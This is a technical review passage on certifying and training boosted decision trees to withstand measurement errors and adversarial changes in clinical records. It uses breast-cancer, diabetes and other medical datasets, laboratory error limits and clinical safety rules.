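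Smoothing research in 2025 and 2026 has focused on neural networks, and there still seems to be no exact method for ordinary boosted trees. A hospital with an XGBoost or LightGBM model could use sampling instead. At the LightGBM speed measured in *TabBioMed*, scoring 100,000 noisy copies of a patient's record would take about two seconds. The model would first need to be trained on noisy records, and the certificate would be probabilistic.

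## What robustness costs in accuracy on breast-cancer and diabetes data

Much of the medical evidence on robust boosted trees comes from two small public datasets. On the breast-cancer data, robust training barely raises the test error. On the diabetes data, boosting on the worst-case bound raises the test error by about five percentage points, and the robust test error is still no lower than that of a model that predicts "no diabetes" for everyone.

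### 683 cell samples and 768 women

The breast-cancer records come from William Wolberg, a doctor at the University of Wisconsin, who graded cells from breast lumps. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992) contains 699 samples from 1989 to 1991. Each has nine scores from 1 to 10, for features such as clump thickness, uniformity of cell size and mitoses (dividing cells). Robustness researchers mostly use the copy that National Taiwan University distributes for its machine-learning library LIBSVM, which leaves out 16 samples with missing values. About 65% of the remaining 683 samples are benign.

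The LIBSVM copy has ten features instead of nine. According to mldata's *breast-cancer* (2010), a mirror of the file, the extra one is the sample's ID number. Chen and colleagues report ten features, as do Andriushchenko and Hein, so their models could apparently split on the ID. The ID has no biological meaning, but it might indicate when a sample arrived, and earlier samples were more often malignant (46% of the first batch of 367, compared with less than a quarter of the later ones). The budget also lets the ID change, so some of the flips that a verifier finds may involve changes to the ID. OpenML, another repository, removed the IDs from its copy.

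The diabetes dataset covers 768 women of Pima heritage aged 21 or older, 35% of whom have diabetes. Many of its zeros stand for missing values, since a BMI or blood pressure of zero is impossible. *Colon Tissues*, a documentation file for the R language that also covers this dataset, describes a cleaned version with 392 records. Nearly half the women therefore lack at least one measurement, usually insulin.

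Both robustness papers hold back a fifth of each dataset for testing, which gives 137 breast samples and 154 women.

### The budgets in clinical units

On the breast-cancer data, both papers use an L∞ budget of 0.3 of each feature's range, which is 2.7 steps on the ten-point scale. All nine scores can change by that much at once. The verifier also allows fractional scores, so a score of 1 can rise to 3.7 and cross a threshold at 3.5. A pathologist, who gives whole-number scores, would have to be wrong by three steps to cross it.

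On the diabetes data, Andriushchenko and Hein use a budget of 0.05.

| Feature | Range in the data | Budget of 0.05 | Zeros that mean "missing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 0 to 199 | 10 | 5 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 0 to 122 | 6 | 35 |
| Skin-fold thickness (mm) | 0 to 99 | 5 | 227 |
| Insulin (µU/mL) | 0 to 846 | 42 | 374 |
| BMI (kg/m²) | 0 to 67.1 | 3.4 | 11 |
| Pregnancies | 0 to 17 | 0.85 | none |
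| Family-history score | 0.08 to 2.42 | 0.12 | none |
| Age (years) | 21 to 81 | 3 | none |

The false zeros widen the budget by stretching the range. The lowest genuine glucose value is 44, so without the zeros a budget of 0.05 would be about 8 mg/dL instead of 10.

Chen and colleagues trained their diabetes models with a budget of 0.2, equivalent to 40 mg/dL of glucose and 12 years of age. Andriushchenko and Hein reduced the budget so that robust models could still have a test error close to that of ordinary ones. They therefore measured the loss of accuracy at a budget chosen to keep that loss small.

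### Error rates on the two datasets

The table shows Andriushchenko and Hein's results, including their own runs of robust XGBoost. Each entry gives the test error followed by the robust test error, in per cent. The trees have a depth of 4.

| Model | Breast cancer (0.3) | Diabetes (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.7 / 81.0 | 22.7 / 55.2 |
| Trees trained on attacked copies | 0.0 / 27.0 | 26.6 / 46.8 |
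| Robust XGBoost trees | 0.7 / 13.1 | 22.1 / 40.3 |
| Trees boosted on the bound | 0.7 / 6.6 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| Ordinary stumps | 2.9 / 98.5 | 24.7 / 54.5 |
| Robust XGBoost stumps | 8.8 / 16.8 | 23.4 / 30.5 |
| Stumps boosted on the bound | 4.4 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 33.1 |
| Stumps boosted on the exact loss | 5.1 / 10.9 | 27.3 / 31.8 |

On the breast-cancer data, boosting trees on the bound cuts the robust test error from 81.0% to 6.6% with no change in test error. On the diabetes data, it cuts the robust error by about 20 points but raises the test error by 4.6 points.

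Robust XGBoost with three stumps has the lowest robust error on the diabetes data, 30.5%, and its test error is 0.7 percentage points above that of ordinary trees. The model boosted on the exact loss is a single stump, which applies one cut-off to one measurement. Both models are small enough that neither needs an elaborate verifier.

Tree depth also affects robustness. With ordinary training on the diabetes data, trees of depth 2, 4 and 8 have almost the same test error (22.7%, 22.7% and 22.1%), but their robust errors are 44.8%, 55.2% and 83.1%. A hospital should therefore try shallower trees before it turns to robust training.

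Robust training can sometimes reduce the test error. In Chen and colleagues' original experiments, robust XGBoost was slightly more accurate than ordinary XGBoost on both datasets, with test errors of 2.2% against 3.6% for breast cancer and 21.4% against 22.7% for diabetes. They suggest that robust splits avoid thresholds with many records nearby, which also protects the tree from random noise in the training data. For a single decision tree on the diabetes data, though, robust splitting raised the test error from 25.3% to 31.2%.

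### One patient is 0.7 percentage points

The test sets are so small that a single patient changes the error by 0.7 percentage points. The next table gives the boosted-tree results as numbers of patients, with 95% Wilson confidence intervals in brackets.

| Data | Model | Wrong as recorded | Wrong within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (137) | Ordinary | 1 (0–4%) | 111 (74–87%) |
| | Robust XGBoost | 1 (0–4%) | 18 (8–20%) |
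| | Boosted on the bound | 1 (0–4%) | 9 (3–12%) |
| Diabetes (154) | Ordinary | 35 (17–30%) | 85 (47–63%) |
| | Robust XGBoost | 34 (16–29%) | 62 (33–48%) |
| | Boosted on the bound | 42 (21–35%) | 55 (29–44%) |

On the breast-cancer data, the gains in robustness over ordinary training are far too large to be due to chance. The loss of accuracy on the diabetes data is much less certain, because it amounts to seven patients.

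Both models were tested on the same patients, so overlapping intervals don't determine whether the difference in accuracy is significant. McNemar's test compares the models using only the patients that one classifies correctly and the other doesn't. By this test, a difference of seven patients is significant at the 5% level only if the robust model corrects at most one of the ordinary model's 35 mistakes. If it corrects two and makes nine new ones, the p-value is 0.07. The published tables don't include these counts. The intervals also ignore the variation from splitting the data differently and retraining.

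### Predicting "no diabetes" for everyone

A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, because measurement errors can't change its predictions. In the diabetes data, 35% of the women have diabetes. If the test set has the same mix, a model that always predicts "no diabetes" has a test error and a robust test error of 35%, or about 54 of the 154 test patients.

On the diabetes data, giving every patient the same answer has an error of 35%. Trees boosted on the bound have a robust error of 35.7%, or 55 patients, compared with 40.3% for robust XGBoost trees. The three stumps misclassify about seven fewer patients in the worst case than the constant answer, but the confidence interval for their robust error runs from 24% to 38%, which includes 35%. None of these models is clearly better in the worst case than the constant answer.

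On the diabetes data, the drop in robust error from 55.2% to 35.7% is less impressive than it looks, because answering "no diabetes" every time is wrong for about 35% of patients. The robust trees can still be useful, since that constant answer misses every case of diabetes. On the breast-cancer data, answering "benign" every time is also wrong for 35% of patients, so the robust trees' 6.6% robust error is a real improvement.

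In *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, Vos and Verwer (2023) noticed the same problem in their earlier paper on GROOT, a method for robust trees and forests. The budgets in that paper were too large for any model to do much better than always predicting the majority class, so they chose smaller ones in the new paper.

### Smaller budgets and three more medical datasets

Relabelling changes the predictions at a trained tree's leaves but keeps its splits. If allowed changes to their data can put two patients with different diagnoses in the same leaf, the tree can't classify both correctly under every allowed change. The algorithm finds the smallest set of patients whose removal eliminates all such conflicts, then labels each leaf with the diagnosis of the remaining patients who can reach it. For a single tree, this gives the labels with the lowest robust error on the training data.

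Vos and Verwer applied this to gradient-boosted ensembles of 100 trees and tested each model on five different fifths of the data. The table shows the average test error followed by the average robust test error for each of their medical datasets. SPECTF consists of measurements from heart scans.

| Data (records) | Budget | Constant answer | Ordinary boosting | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
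| Breast cancer, original (683) | 0.1 | 35 | 3.8 / 12.7 | 3.5 / 6.3 |
| Breast cancer, diagnostic (569) | 0.05 | 37 | 8.3 / 39.4 | 6.9 / 17.9 |
| Parkinson's disease (195) | 0.05 | 25 | 13.3 / 50.8 | 14.9 / 24.1 |
| Diabetes (768) | 0.01 | 35 | 25.8 / 40.4 | 28.1 / 30.3 |
| SPECTF heart (349) | 0.005 | 27 | 12.9 / 13.7 | 12.0 / 12.3 |

The test error falls on three datasets and rises by about two points on the other two. On the diabetes data, perturbations are limited to only 2 mg/dL of glucose and seven months of age, yet under them the ordinary ensemble does worse than always predicting the same class. A single ordinary tree of depth 5 has a test error of 26.3%, nearly the same as the ensemble's, but a robust error of just 29.2%. Boosting improved accuracy by half a point but raised robust error by eleven points.

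On the diabetes data, the loss in accuracy also depends on the type of ensemble. At this small budget, relabelling a random forest reduced its robust error from 33% to 27% and left its test error at 23%.

Smoothed stumps give the best diabetes results, though for easier budgets. Horváth and colleagues limited the total change to 0.05, which is 10 mg/dL of glucose if only glucose changes. Their boosted model had a test error of 22.1% and a certified error of 27.9%, compared with 27.3% and 31.8% for Wang and colleagues' method. Ordinary training had a test error of 25.3%. With an L2 budget of the same size, the smoothed model's test and certified errors were 20.1% and 28.6%.

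On the breast-cancer data, the total allowed change was 1.0, or nine steps shared among all the scores. The smoothed model classified all 137 unaltered samples correctly and had a certified error of 16.1%. Wang and colleagues' model had an error of 1.5% on the unaltered samples and a certified error of 35.8%, which is no better than answering "benign" every time.

The largest medical dataset in any of these experiments has 768 records. Intensive-care databases such as MIMIC and eICU have many more patients and features, and the loss of accuracy from robust training could be quite different there. With more data, robust training would help less by reducing overfitting, but the algorithm would also have more stable features to choose from.

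### Why the diabetes data are harder

Some robust errors are unavoidable for any model. If two patients have different diagnoses and their ranges of possible values overlap, errors in the data could give both the same record. The model can return only one answer for that record, so at least one patient could be misclassified.

Vos and Verwer (2021) use such pairs to derive a lower bound on the number of robust errors in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. They match as many pairs as possible, using each patient at most once, and each matched pair adds at least one robust error.

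The six patients from earlier sections, whose glucose readings may be off by 5 mg/dL, are an example. The possible range for the patient without diabetes at 122 overlaps with the ranges for the patients with diabetes at 125 and 128, and no other patients with different diagnoses have overlapping ranges. Both overlaps involve the patient at 122, so only one pair can be matched, and every model makes at least one robust error. The split at 114 makes exactly one, so no model can make fewer on these patients.

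Two breast samples overlap only if all nine scores are within 5.4 steps of each other. Among the first ten records in mldata's listing, the only malignant sample scores 10 for uniformity of cell size, and an error can lower that only to 7.3. Eight of the nine benign samples score 4 or less, so an error can't raise them above 6.7. The ninth benign sample scores 8, but it scores 1 for marginal adhesion and the malignant sample scores 8, so those ranges don't overlap either.

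In Andriushchenko and Hein's plots, none of the robust model's thresholds is above 0.7, which is 7.3 on the ten-point scale. A higher threshold would be useless in the worst case, because a perturbation could push even a score of 10 below it.

Two women in the diabetes data overlap when their glucose is within 20 mg/dL, their BMI within 6.7, their age within six years, and so on for all eight features. These conditions are much easier to meet than those for the breast-cancer data, because the women's values vary less relative to the limits. Women with and without diabetes also overlap before any error is added, as the ordinary test error of 23% shows. Many women are close to any useful cut-off, so moving it to protect some of them misclassifies others.

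### Missed diagnoses and miscalibrated risks

The published tables for these datasets combine missed diagnoses and false alarms into one error rate, although the difference would matter to a hospital. Suppose 54 of the 154 women in the diabetes test set have the disease. If the 42 mistakes made by the trees boosted on the bound were all missed cases, their sensitivity (the share of cases detected) would be 22%. If the mistakes were all false alarms, sensitivity would be 100% and specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) would be 58%.

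The 6.6% robust error on the breast-cancer data is also less reassuring if most of the errors are missed cancers. About 48 of the 137 test samples should be malignant. If all nine robust errors are among them, measurement errors could make the model miss nearly one cancer in five.

Robust training may also push a model towards the more common answer, because that answer is safest. When Vos and Verwer relabelled a random forest for Parkinson's disease, its accuracy fell from 91% to 76%, close to the 75% it would score by always giving the more common answer. Most records in that dataset come from people with the disease, so the relabelled forest probably diagnoses almost everyone with it.

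Verifiers already check patients one at a time, so a study could report sensitivity and specificity within the budget just by counting the certified patients separately for each diagnosis. If a hospital lowers its cut-off to catch more cases, it has to run the verifier again, because patients who were safely on one side of the old cut-off may be close to the new one.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, may also get worse. With a split at 126.5 mg/dL, one of the four example patients below the threshold has diabetes, and both patients above it do. Boosting on the worst-case loss gives both sides a score of zero, which corresponds to a risk of 50%. The training algorithm would reject this split, but in general ambiguous patients move scores towards zero.

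A hospital can easily repair miscalibration by using a separate set of patients to fit an increasing function that converts scores into observed risks. Every certificate remains valid as long as the hospital applies the same function to the cut-off.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Every model eventually has to give up accuracy for robustness as the perturbation budget ε grows. At ε = 0.5, a perturbation can move every feature to the middle of its range, so all patients could have the same record. No model can then have a lower robust error than one that always predicts the more common class. For breast cancer, the robust error must therefore rise from 6.6% at ε = 0.3 to at least about 35% at ε = 0.5.

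For smaller budgets, overlapping ranges limit robustness but don't necessarily reduce accuracy. If we consider only the patients at 122 and 128, a cut-off just above 122 classifies both correctly, so the test error is zero. The patient at 128 is safe because that reading can fall only to 123. The patient at 122 is vulnerable, but any cut-off would leave at least one of the two vulnerable.

The patients at 122 and 125 are less than 5 mg/dL apart. If the model classifies both correctly, an error can give either patient the other's reading, so both are vulnerable. The only way to protect one is to misclassify the other. Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict on a given set of patients only if two people with different diagnoses are within ε of each other; being within 2ε is not enough.

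If there are no such people, some model has both zero test error and the lowest possible robust error. But that model may need a separate tiny region around each vulnerable patient, and a model that memorises individual patients is unlikely to work on new ones. The practical obstacle is then learning from a few hundred records.

Poor training algorithms seem to explain little of the loss in accuracy, at least for small trees. Vos and Verwer (2021) computed depth-2 trees for six datasets and proved that they had the lowest possible robust error on the training data for that depth. Existing fast methods nearly matched the robust accuracy of these trees.

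Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give a stronger argument for a trade-off, but for a simpler kind of model, the rule list. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. If each rule tests one yes-or-no feature, changing one value in any patient's record can make the first rule apply. If that rule predicts "no diabetes", every patient with diabetes is either already misclassified or can be misclassified after one change, so the robust error is at least the share of patients with diabetes. Hsu and colleagues conclude that such a list can have a low robust error only if one class is rare.

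The theorem doesn't cover small errors in numerical values, or boosted ensembles, in which trees that don't use a wrong entry can outvote those that do. Hsu and colleagues also provide evidence that a tree can be robust without losing much accuracy. Many different trees often have nearly the same accuracy, and those that disagree most with the best tree tend to withstand attacks designed for it. They cite related work in which some of these near-optimal trees were as robust as trees trained for robustness. A hospital could therefore search among similarly accurate models for a robust one. Hsu and colleagues propose switching models after an attack, but this is less helpful against accidental errors because nobody may notice them.

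Vos and Verwer gave GROOT a setting, ρ, that controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of records near a threshold that the adversary may move during training. A hospital that expects few large errors can choose a low ρ to keep more accuracy.

The same reasoning helps in choosing between finished models. Suppose a share q of the diabetes patients have the worst possible error within the budget in their records, and everyone else's record is exact. Out of 154 patients, the ordinary trees should misclassify 35 + 50q, the trees boosted on the bound 42 + 13q, and the three robust XGBoost stumps 36 + 11q. The trees boosted on the bound misclassify fewer patients than the ordinary trees only when q exceeds 19%, while the stumps do so above about 3%. Real errors are rarely the worst possible, so the share of faulty records would have to be higher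 in both cases.

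## Which errors in clinical records a certificate covers

Most of the experiments so far let every feature change by the same share of its range. Errors in hospital records are less uniform. A laboratory usually measures potassium to within a few per cent, while a typing slip can turn a weight of 100 kg into 10. A certificate does not cover errors outside its budget, so a hospital has to compare that budget with the errors in its own records.

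### Laboratory error and natural variation

US laboratories that run moderately or highly complex tests must take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside programme sends them samples and grades the results. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, sets the limits. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing* (2024) allows these errors:

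- Glucose: 8% or 6 mg/dL, whichever is greater
- Creatinine (a marker of kidney function): 10% or 0.2 mg/dL, whichever is greater
- Potassium: 0.3 mmol/L

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) dates the change to January 2025. The old limits were 10% or 6 mg/dL for glucose, 15% or 0.3 mg/dL for creatinine and 0.5 mmol/L for potassium. The fixed amounts matter at low concentrations, where CMS considers a percentage alone too strict. For a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the allowed error of 0.2 mg/dL is 20%.

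Each limit gives only a rough budget for one feature. The rule that introduced the limits explains that CMS intended them for grading test samples, not as performance specifications for laboratories (CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022)). Proficiency testing also starts when a sample reaches the laboratory, so it doesn't detect a tube labelled with the wrong patient's name. No small budget covers that mistake, because it replaces every result from the tube at once.

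A patient's true values also vary from day to day. *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation studies* (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2020) puts the within-person standard deviation in healthy adults at 5.0% for glucose and 1.2% for HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over the past few months. This variation matters when a model predicts something lasting, such as diabetes, from one blood sample, even though it isn't an error. For glucose at 124 mg/dL, two standard deviations are about 12 mg/dL, which is more than the laboratory limit. For HbA1c, the laboratory limit of 8% is much larger than the natural variation.

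The right budget can also depend on the patient. In *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood*, Sufrate-Vergara, Moreno-Parro and colleagues (2026) found that potassium varied within a person by 4.0% in healthy people and 6.8% in haemodialysis patients. At the dialysis patients' median of 4.8 mmol/L, one standard deviation of this variation is 0.33 mmol/L, which exceeds the laboratory limit.

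Laboratories combine measurement variation and within-person variation when they compare a patient's successive results. For creatinine, *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* uses 2.5% for the first and 4.7% for the second. Chance alone should produce a difference larger than 19% (√2 × 2.58 × √(2.5² + 4.7²)) in at most one pair of results in a hundred. The factor √2 accounts for variation in both results. Without it, the formula gives a budget of about 14% for a single result.

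### A budget for one patient

Suppose the patient with a glucose of 124 and a BMI of 25 also has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL and a potassium of 4.2 mmol/L. The CMS limits don't cover BMI, so we assume the weight (72.3 kg) may be wrong by 2 kg and the height (170 cm) by 2 cm.

| Feature | Recorded | Possible true values | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 124 | 114.8 to 134.8 | 10.8 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 |
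| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.2 | 3.9 to 4.5 | 0.3 |
| BMI (kg/m²) | 25 | 23.7 to 26.4 | 1.4 |

The glucose range extends further above the recorded value than below it because the 8% applies to the true value, and 8% of 134.8 is more than 8% of 114.8. Using the larger distance in both directions keeps the proof sound.

Write εᵢ for the budget of feature i. Requiring |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature is the same as requiring

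max |δᵢ| / εᵢ ≤ 1.

If we divide each column and its thresholds by that feature's budget, we get a standard L∞ problem with ε = 1, and the L∞ verifiers in the earlier sections work unchanged. The patient's glucose becomes 11.48, between thresholds at 11.20 and 11.67, and BMI becomes 17.9, with its threshold at 21.4. Our ensemble doesn't use creatinine or potassium. Both glucose thresholds are within 1 of the patient's value and the BMI threshold is not, so the worst total is again −0.2 and the patient is robust. The prediction first flips at a distance of 3.6 scaled units, where the original BMI passes 30.

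The uniform benchmark budget for the diabetes data allows almost the same glucose error, but it also lets age change by three years. Few hospitals are that unsure of a patient's date of birth.

### Rounding, biased devices and unit mistakes

Rounding errors are small and bounded, so an L∞ budget describes them well. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* covers about 850,000 systolic pressures that nursing assistants measured by hand. The assistants were trained to read to an even digit, so a fifth of the readings should have ended in 0, but 32.8% did. Rounding to the nearest ten changes a reading by at most 5 mmHg.

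Staff may also round towards one side of a threshold. *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements* reports suspected avoidance of 140 mmHg, the usual cut-off for high blood pressure, in trials with pregnant women. A budget of a few mmHg still covers such errors. Treating them as random noise would underestimate their effect, because a tree trained on clinical data may well split near 140.

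Much larger errors occur at some convenient values. In four hospitals, 36.0 °C made up 15% of 4.4 million temperature readings. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* estimates that 11.3% of all readings were wrongly entered as 36.0. Such an entry could conceal a fever, so the budget for temperature should be wide at exactly 36.0 and narrow elsewhere.

A biased device shifts every patient's reading the same way. Proficiency testing can miss this because CMS sometimes allows the average result from similar instruments to be the target, which shifts with any bias they all share. An L∞ budget at least as large as the bias covers it for one patient. Over a whole test set, the robust test error overstates the harm because it uses the worst direction for each patient separately. For the six patients from the earlier sections and a cut-off of 123.5 mg/dL, a shared bias of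 +5 misclassifies one patient and a bias of −5 misclassifies two, but the robust test error counts all three.

Unit mistakes are too large for any useful L∞ budget. Converting from mmol/L to mg/dL multiplies glucose by 18 and creatinine by 11.312, according to *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* reports that missing or inconsistent units affect up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* describes a glucose entry of 45 that meant 4.5 mmol/L, or 81 mg/dL. A plausibility check might accept it, because 45 mg/dL is a possible, though dangerously low, reading.

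An L0 budget of 1 covers one such mistake, but it also covers every other value the feature could take. The realistic alternatives are few (a value 18 times too large or too small, or a misplaced decimal point), so a hospital can run the model on each of them. Our patient's glucose is 6.9 mmol/L. If someone enters 6.9 in the mg/dL column, the total is −0.4 and the prediction does not change. If a laboratory switches all its results to other units, several features change at once, and an L0 budget of 1 does not cover that.

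### What rescaling cannot express

Dividing glucose by a constant gives every patient the same budget in mg/dL, although an 8% error is about 10 mg/dL at a glucose level of 124 mg/dL and 16 mg/dL at 200 mg/dL. A verifier can avoid this by calculating the range for each patient. For training, taking the logarithm of glucose turns a fixed percentage into a fixed distance. This doesn't change how a tree can split the patients, because a logarithm preserves the order of the values. Below 75 mg/dL, where the limit is a fixed 6 mg/dL, the scale would have to be linear.

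Linked features can make a certificate invalid. Suppose a table contains weight and BMI, and the verifier lets weight vary by 2 kg but holds BMI fixed. Another 2 kg would raise the BMI of a 170 cm tall patient from 29.5 to 30.2, so the verifier would miss a threshold at 30. Letting both vary independently is sound but too cautious, because it includes records in which weight rises and BMI falls. If height is reliable, BMI is proportional to weight, and an integer program can include this relationship as a linear constraint.

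Swapped entries are another linked error. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* used implausible BMIs to identify 196 probable errors in height or weight (0.13% of visit records) and attributed some of them to swaps. One swap changes height, weight and BMI, so a certificate needs an L0 budget of 3 to cover it.

Categories have no natural distance between them, so rescaling cannot turn a change from "yes" to "no" into a small measurement error. The same study compared each visit with earlier ones and found that in 12.11% of visit records, a history of hypertension was marked as absent although an earlier record contained it. For diabetes the figure was 6.12%. These contradictions are far more common than the implausible BMIs. Covering them requires an L0 budget or a joint certificate for numbers and categories, as with smoothed stumps.

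Missing values have the same problem. If BMI is missing, the verifier can allow it any plausible value. With an exact glucose of 124, our patient's total is then at most −0.8, so no plausible BMI would change a prediction of "no diabetes". With an 8% error in glucose as well, the total can reach +0.4. The verifier also has to include the branch each tree uses for missing values, because the prediction itself depends on it. Zeros that stand for missing values, as in the diabetes data, must first be marked as missing.

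Values beyond a detection limit are easier. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives the example of a D-dimer blood clot test result reported as ">7650". The true value can be anything above 7,650, and a tree can handle a range with no upper end.

### Training with a separate budget for each feature

TREANT describes possible changes with rules. Each rule names a feature, the values it applies to, the amounts that may be added and a cost, and the adversary can apply rules until a total budget runs out. For example, a rule could let a temperature of exactly 36.0 rise by up to 3 degrees at a cost of 1. An adversary can normally use a rule repeatedly, so if this rule also applied at the new temperature, two applications would add up to 6 degrees. Repeated use suits a deliberate attack better than a measurement error, so a hospital would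 usually allow each rule once. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) verifies trees against rules of the same form.

Like boosting on the bound, TREANT chooses leaf values by assuming that each training record that could reach either leaf ends up in the worse one. Later splits can make a different change to a record more harmful than the one the algorithm assumed. In an example with seven records, Calzavara and colleagues start with a stump whose worst-case squared loss is 5. Choosing the leaf values robustly lowers it to 3.7, but an ordinary further split raises it to 3.75, because one record now adds more loss unaltered than altered. TREANT prevents this by constraining the new leaves, which lowers the loss to 3. Andriushchenko and Hein instead grow the tree first and prune it afterwards.

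GROOT's budgets, which limit how far each feature can change in each direction, are simpler to specify. The user can also forbid changes to a feature, leave them unlimited, or allow changes only to records from one class. If only the records of patients with the disease can change, training concentrates on errors that make a patient with the disease look healthy.

The direction of a one-sided budget depends on whether the starting value is correct or already contains the error. If patients understate their weight, training that starts from a correct record should allow the weight to fall. On the ward, the verifier starts from the understated weight, so it must allow the weight to rise.

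The 2020 GROOT experiments show the danger of using one ε for all features. Vos and Verwer used ε = 0.1 throughout, almost certainly in the data's original units. On the diabetes data, an ordinary tree's accuracy against changes of up to that size was 72.0%, only slightly below GROOT's 72.7%, because a change of 0.1 mg/dL in glucose is negligible. On the diagnostic breast-cancer data, the ordinary tree fell to 34.1% while GROOT kept 92.6%. Some features in that dataset, such as smoothness, span only about 0.1 in total, while cell area runs into the hundreds.

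TREANT and GROOT build single trees and forests. For boosting, the closest match is a cost-aware method by Yizheng Chen and colleagues (2021), a different group from the developers of robust XGBoost. According to *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023), the method extends robust splitting so that each numerical feature can have its own range, based on how hard that feature is to change.

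For accidental errors, a hospital could score each error by its rarity instead of its cost. If the score is −ln(probability), the scores of independent errors can be added, because their probabilities multiply. A false "no" for hypertension, at 12%, would score 2.1, and an implausible height or weight, at 0.13%, would score 6.6. A total budget of 5 would then cover two errors as common as the false "no", but none as rare as the implausible height or weight.

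### Robust embeddings for categories

Kireev and colleagues give each categorical feature a table with the cost of changing any value to any other. The cost of a change can differ from the cost of reversing it, and is infinite if the change is impossible. They also bin numerical features and treat them as categories.

Their method first trains a neural network that represents each category as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training alternates between fitting the rest of the network to unaltered records and adjusting the embeddings to withstand attacks within the cost budget. The attack treats a category as a mixture of several values so it can search in small steps. Boosted trees then train on the embeddings instead of the original codes, without robust training of their own.

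Passing the embeddings directly to the trees did little for robustness, so Kireev and colleagues also merge embeddings. If two diagnosis codes have the same embedding, no tree can separate them, so confusing them cannot change the prediction. This proves robustness to that one kind of error, but a hospital would still need a verifier for all others. The method's benchmark models adversaries with limited money, so its costs would need replacing for clinical use.

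### Deliberate changes to records

A provider that is paid more for sicker patients has a reason to record extra diagnoses, and a patient may distort an answer to qualify for a treatment. Someone with access to the records could also alter them directly. The worst case is a realistic assumption for these changes because the person chooses them for their effect. The budget should reflect how easy each field is to alter. Adding a diagnosis code takes a moment, while falsifying a potassium result requires tampering with a sample or a laboratory system.

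Training can use this difference. *Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models* (Vos, 2020) gives a hypothetical example from payment fraud. An ordinary tree relies on the share of transactions over $10,000, which a fraudster can easily lower, while a robust tree uses the number of transactions and cities instead. In the same way, a wide budget for diagnosis codes would make a clinical model rely more on laboratory results.

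Attacks on health-record models have mostly served as tests. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked a neural network that predicts death in hospital from the MIMIC-III intensive-care records. Their search looks for a change that flips the prediction, and it penalises the total size of the changes so that few entries are altered. Changing many entries at once could make the record show a disease the patient never had. A small change could make the model classify a dying patient as healthy, especially if the patient was already near the decision boundary. This is evidence that someone could change such a network's prediction by manipulating a record, but not that anyone has tried, and boosted trees may behave differently.

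Sun and colleagues had accidental errors in mind. They use the attacks to score each measurement, so that staff can double-check the entries a prediction depends on most. For boosted trees, an exact verifier could produce this list with a guarantee, by letting one feature vary at a time and holding the others fixed. Our patient's list would be empty, because neither glucose nor BMI can flip the prediction alone.

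### Do accidental errors justify worst-case protection?

Accidental errors rarely combine in the most harmful way. Suppose a model uses eight features with independent, normally distributed errors, and the budget for each is two standard deviations. The chance that all eight err by at least half their budget in the harmful direction is about one in 2.5 million. An L∞ certificate must hold even for such combinations, and a model trained for it may lose accuracy as a result, as on the diabetes data.

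Worst-case bounds are usually defended on the grounds that they need no model of the error. This is valuable when errors are neither random nor independent, as when a device is biased or staff avoid recording a blood pressure of 140 mmHg. Simulating random noise could make a classifier look safer than it is under such errors, but a certificate holds for any errors within its budget, however they arise.

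But choosing a budget requires an assumption about the errors. With the same eight features and a budget of two standard deviations for each, there is a 31% chance that at least one error exceeds its budget, which puts the record outside the certificate. Budgets of three standard deviations would reduce this chance to 2%, but fewer patients' records would pass verification.

The objection is much stronger against robust training than against verification. Verifying an ordinary model doesn't reduce its accuracy, and staff can repeat a measurement when a certificate fails. A failed certificate doesn't show whether a flip is likely or nearly impossible, so the hospital could then simulate plausible errors for that patient. If simulations show frequent flips across many patients, robust training may be worth the loss in accuracy.

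## Proving clinical safety rules for critical-care models

A safety rule sets the correct answer in advance for every patient who meets a condition, whereas a stability certificate covers only the records near one patient's record. One such rule is "if blood oxygen is 75% or lower, raise the alarm". To prove that a model follows this rule, a verifier must show that no combination of the patient's other values can make the model classify such a patient as safe.

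A model can be provably stable and still break a clinical safety rule. In the worked ensemble, a patient with a glucose of 250 mg/dL and a BMI of 25 scores 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.2. An error of 5 mg/dL in glucose or 1 point in BMI would not cross any threshold, so a verifier certifies the prediction as stable. But the model predicts "no diabetes" for a patient whose glucose is about twice the usual diagnostic cut-off. Checking the rule "if glucose exceeds 200, predict diabetes" would expose the mistake.

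### Two models for deciding when to call a doctor

Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, checked six rules of this kind on patient data from step-down and intensive care units at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The features describe heart rate, breathing, blood oxygen, blood pressure and the electrocardiogram. When a bedside monitor sounds an alert, the model predicts whether a nurse can deal with it or should call a doctor.

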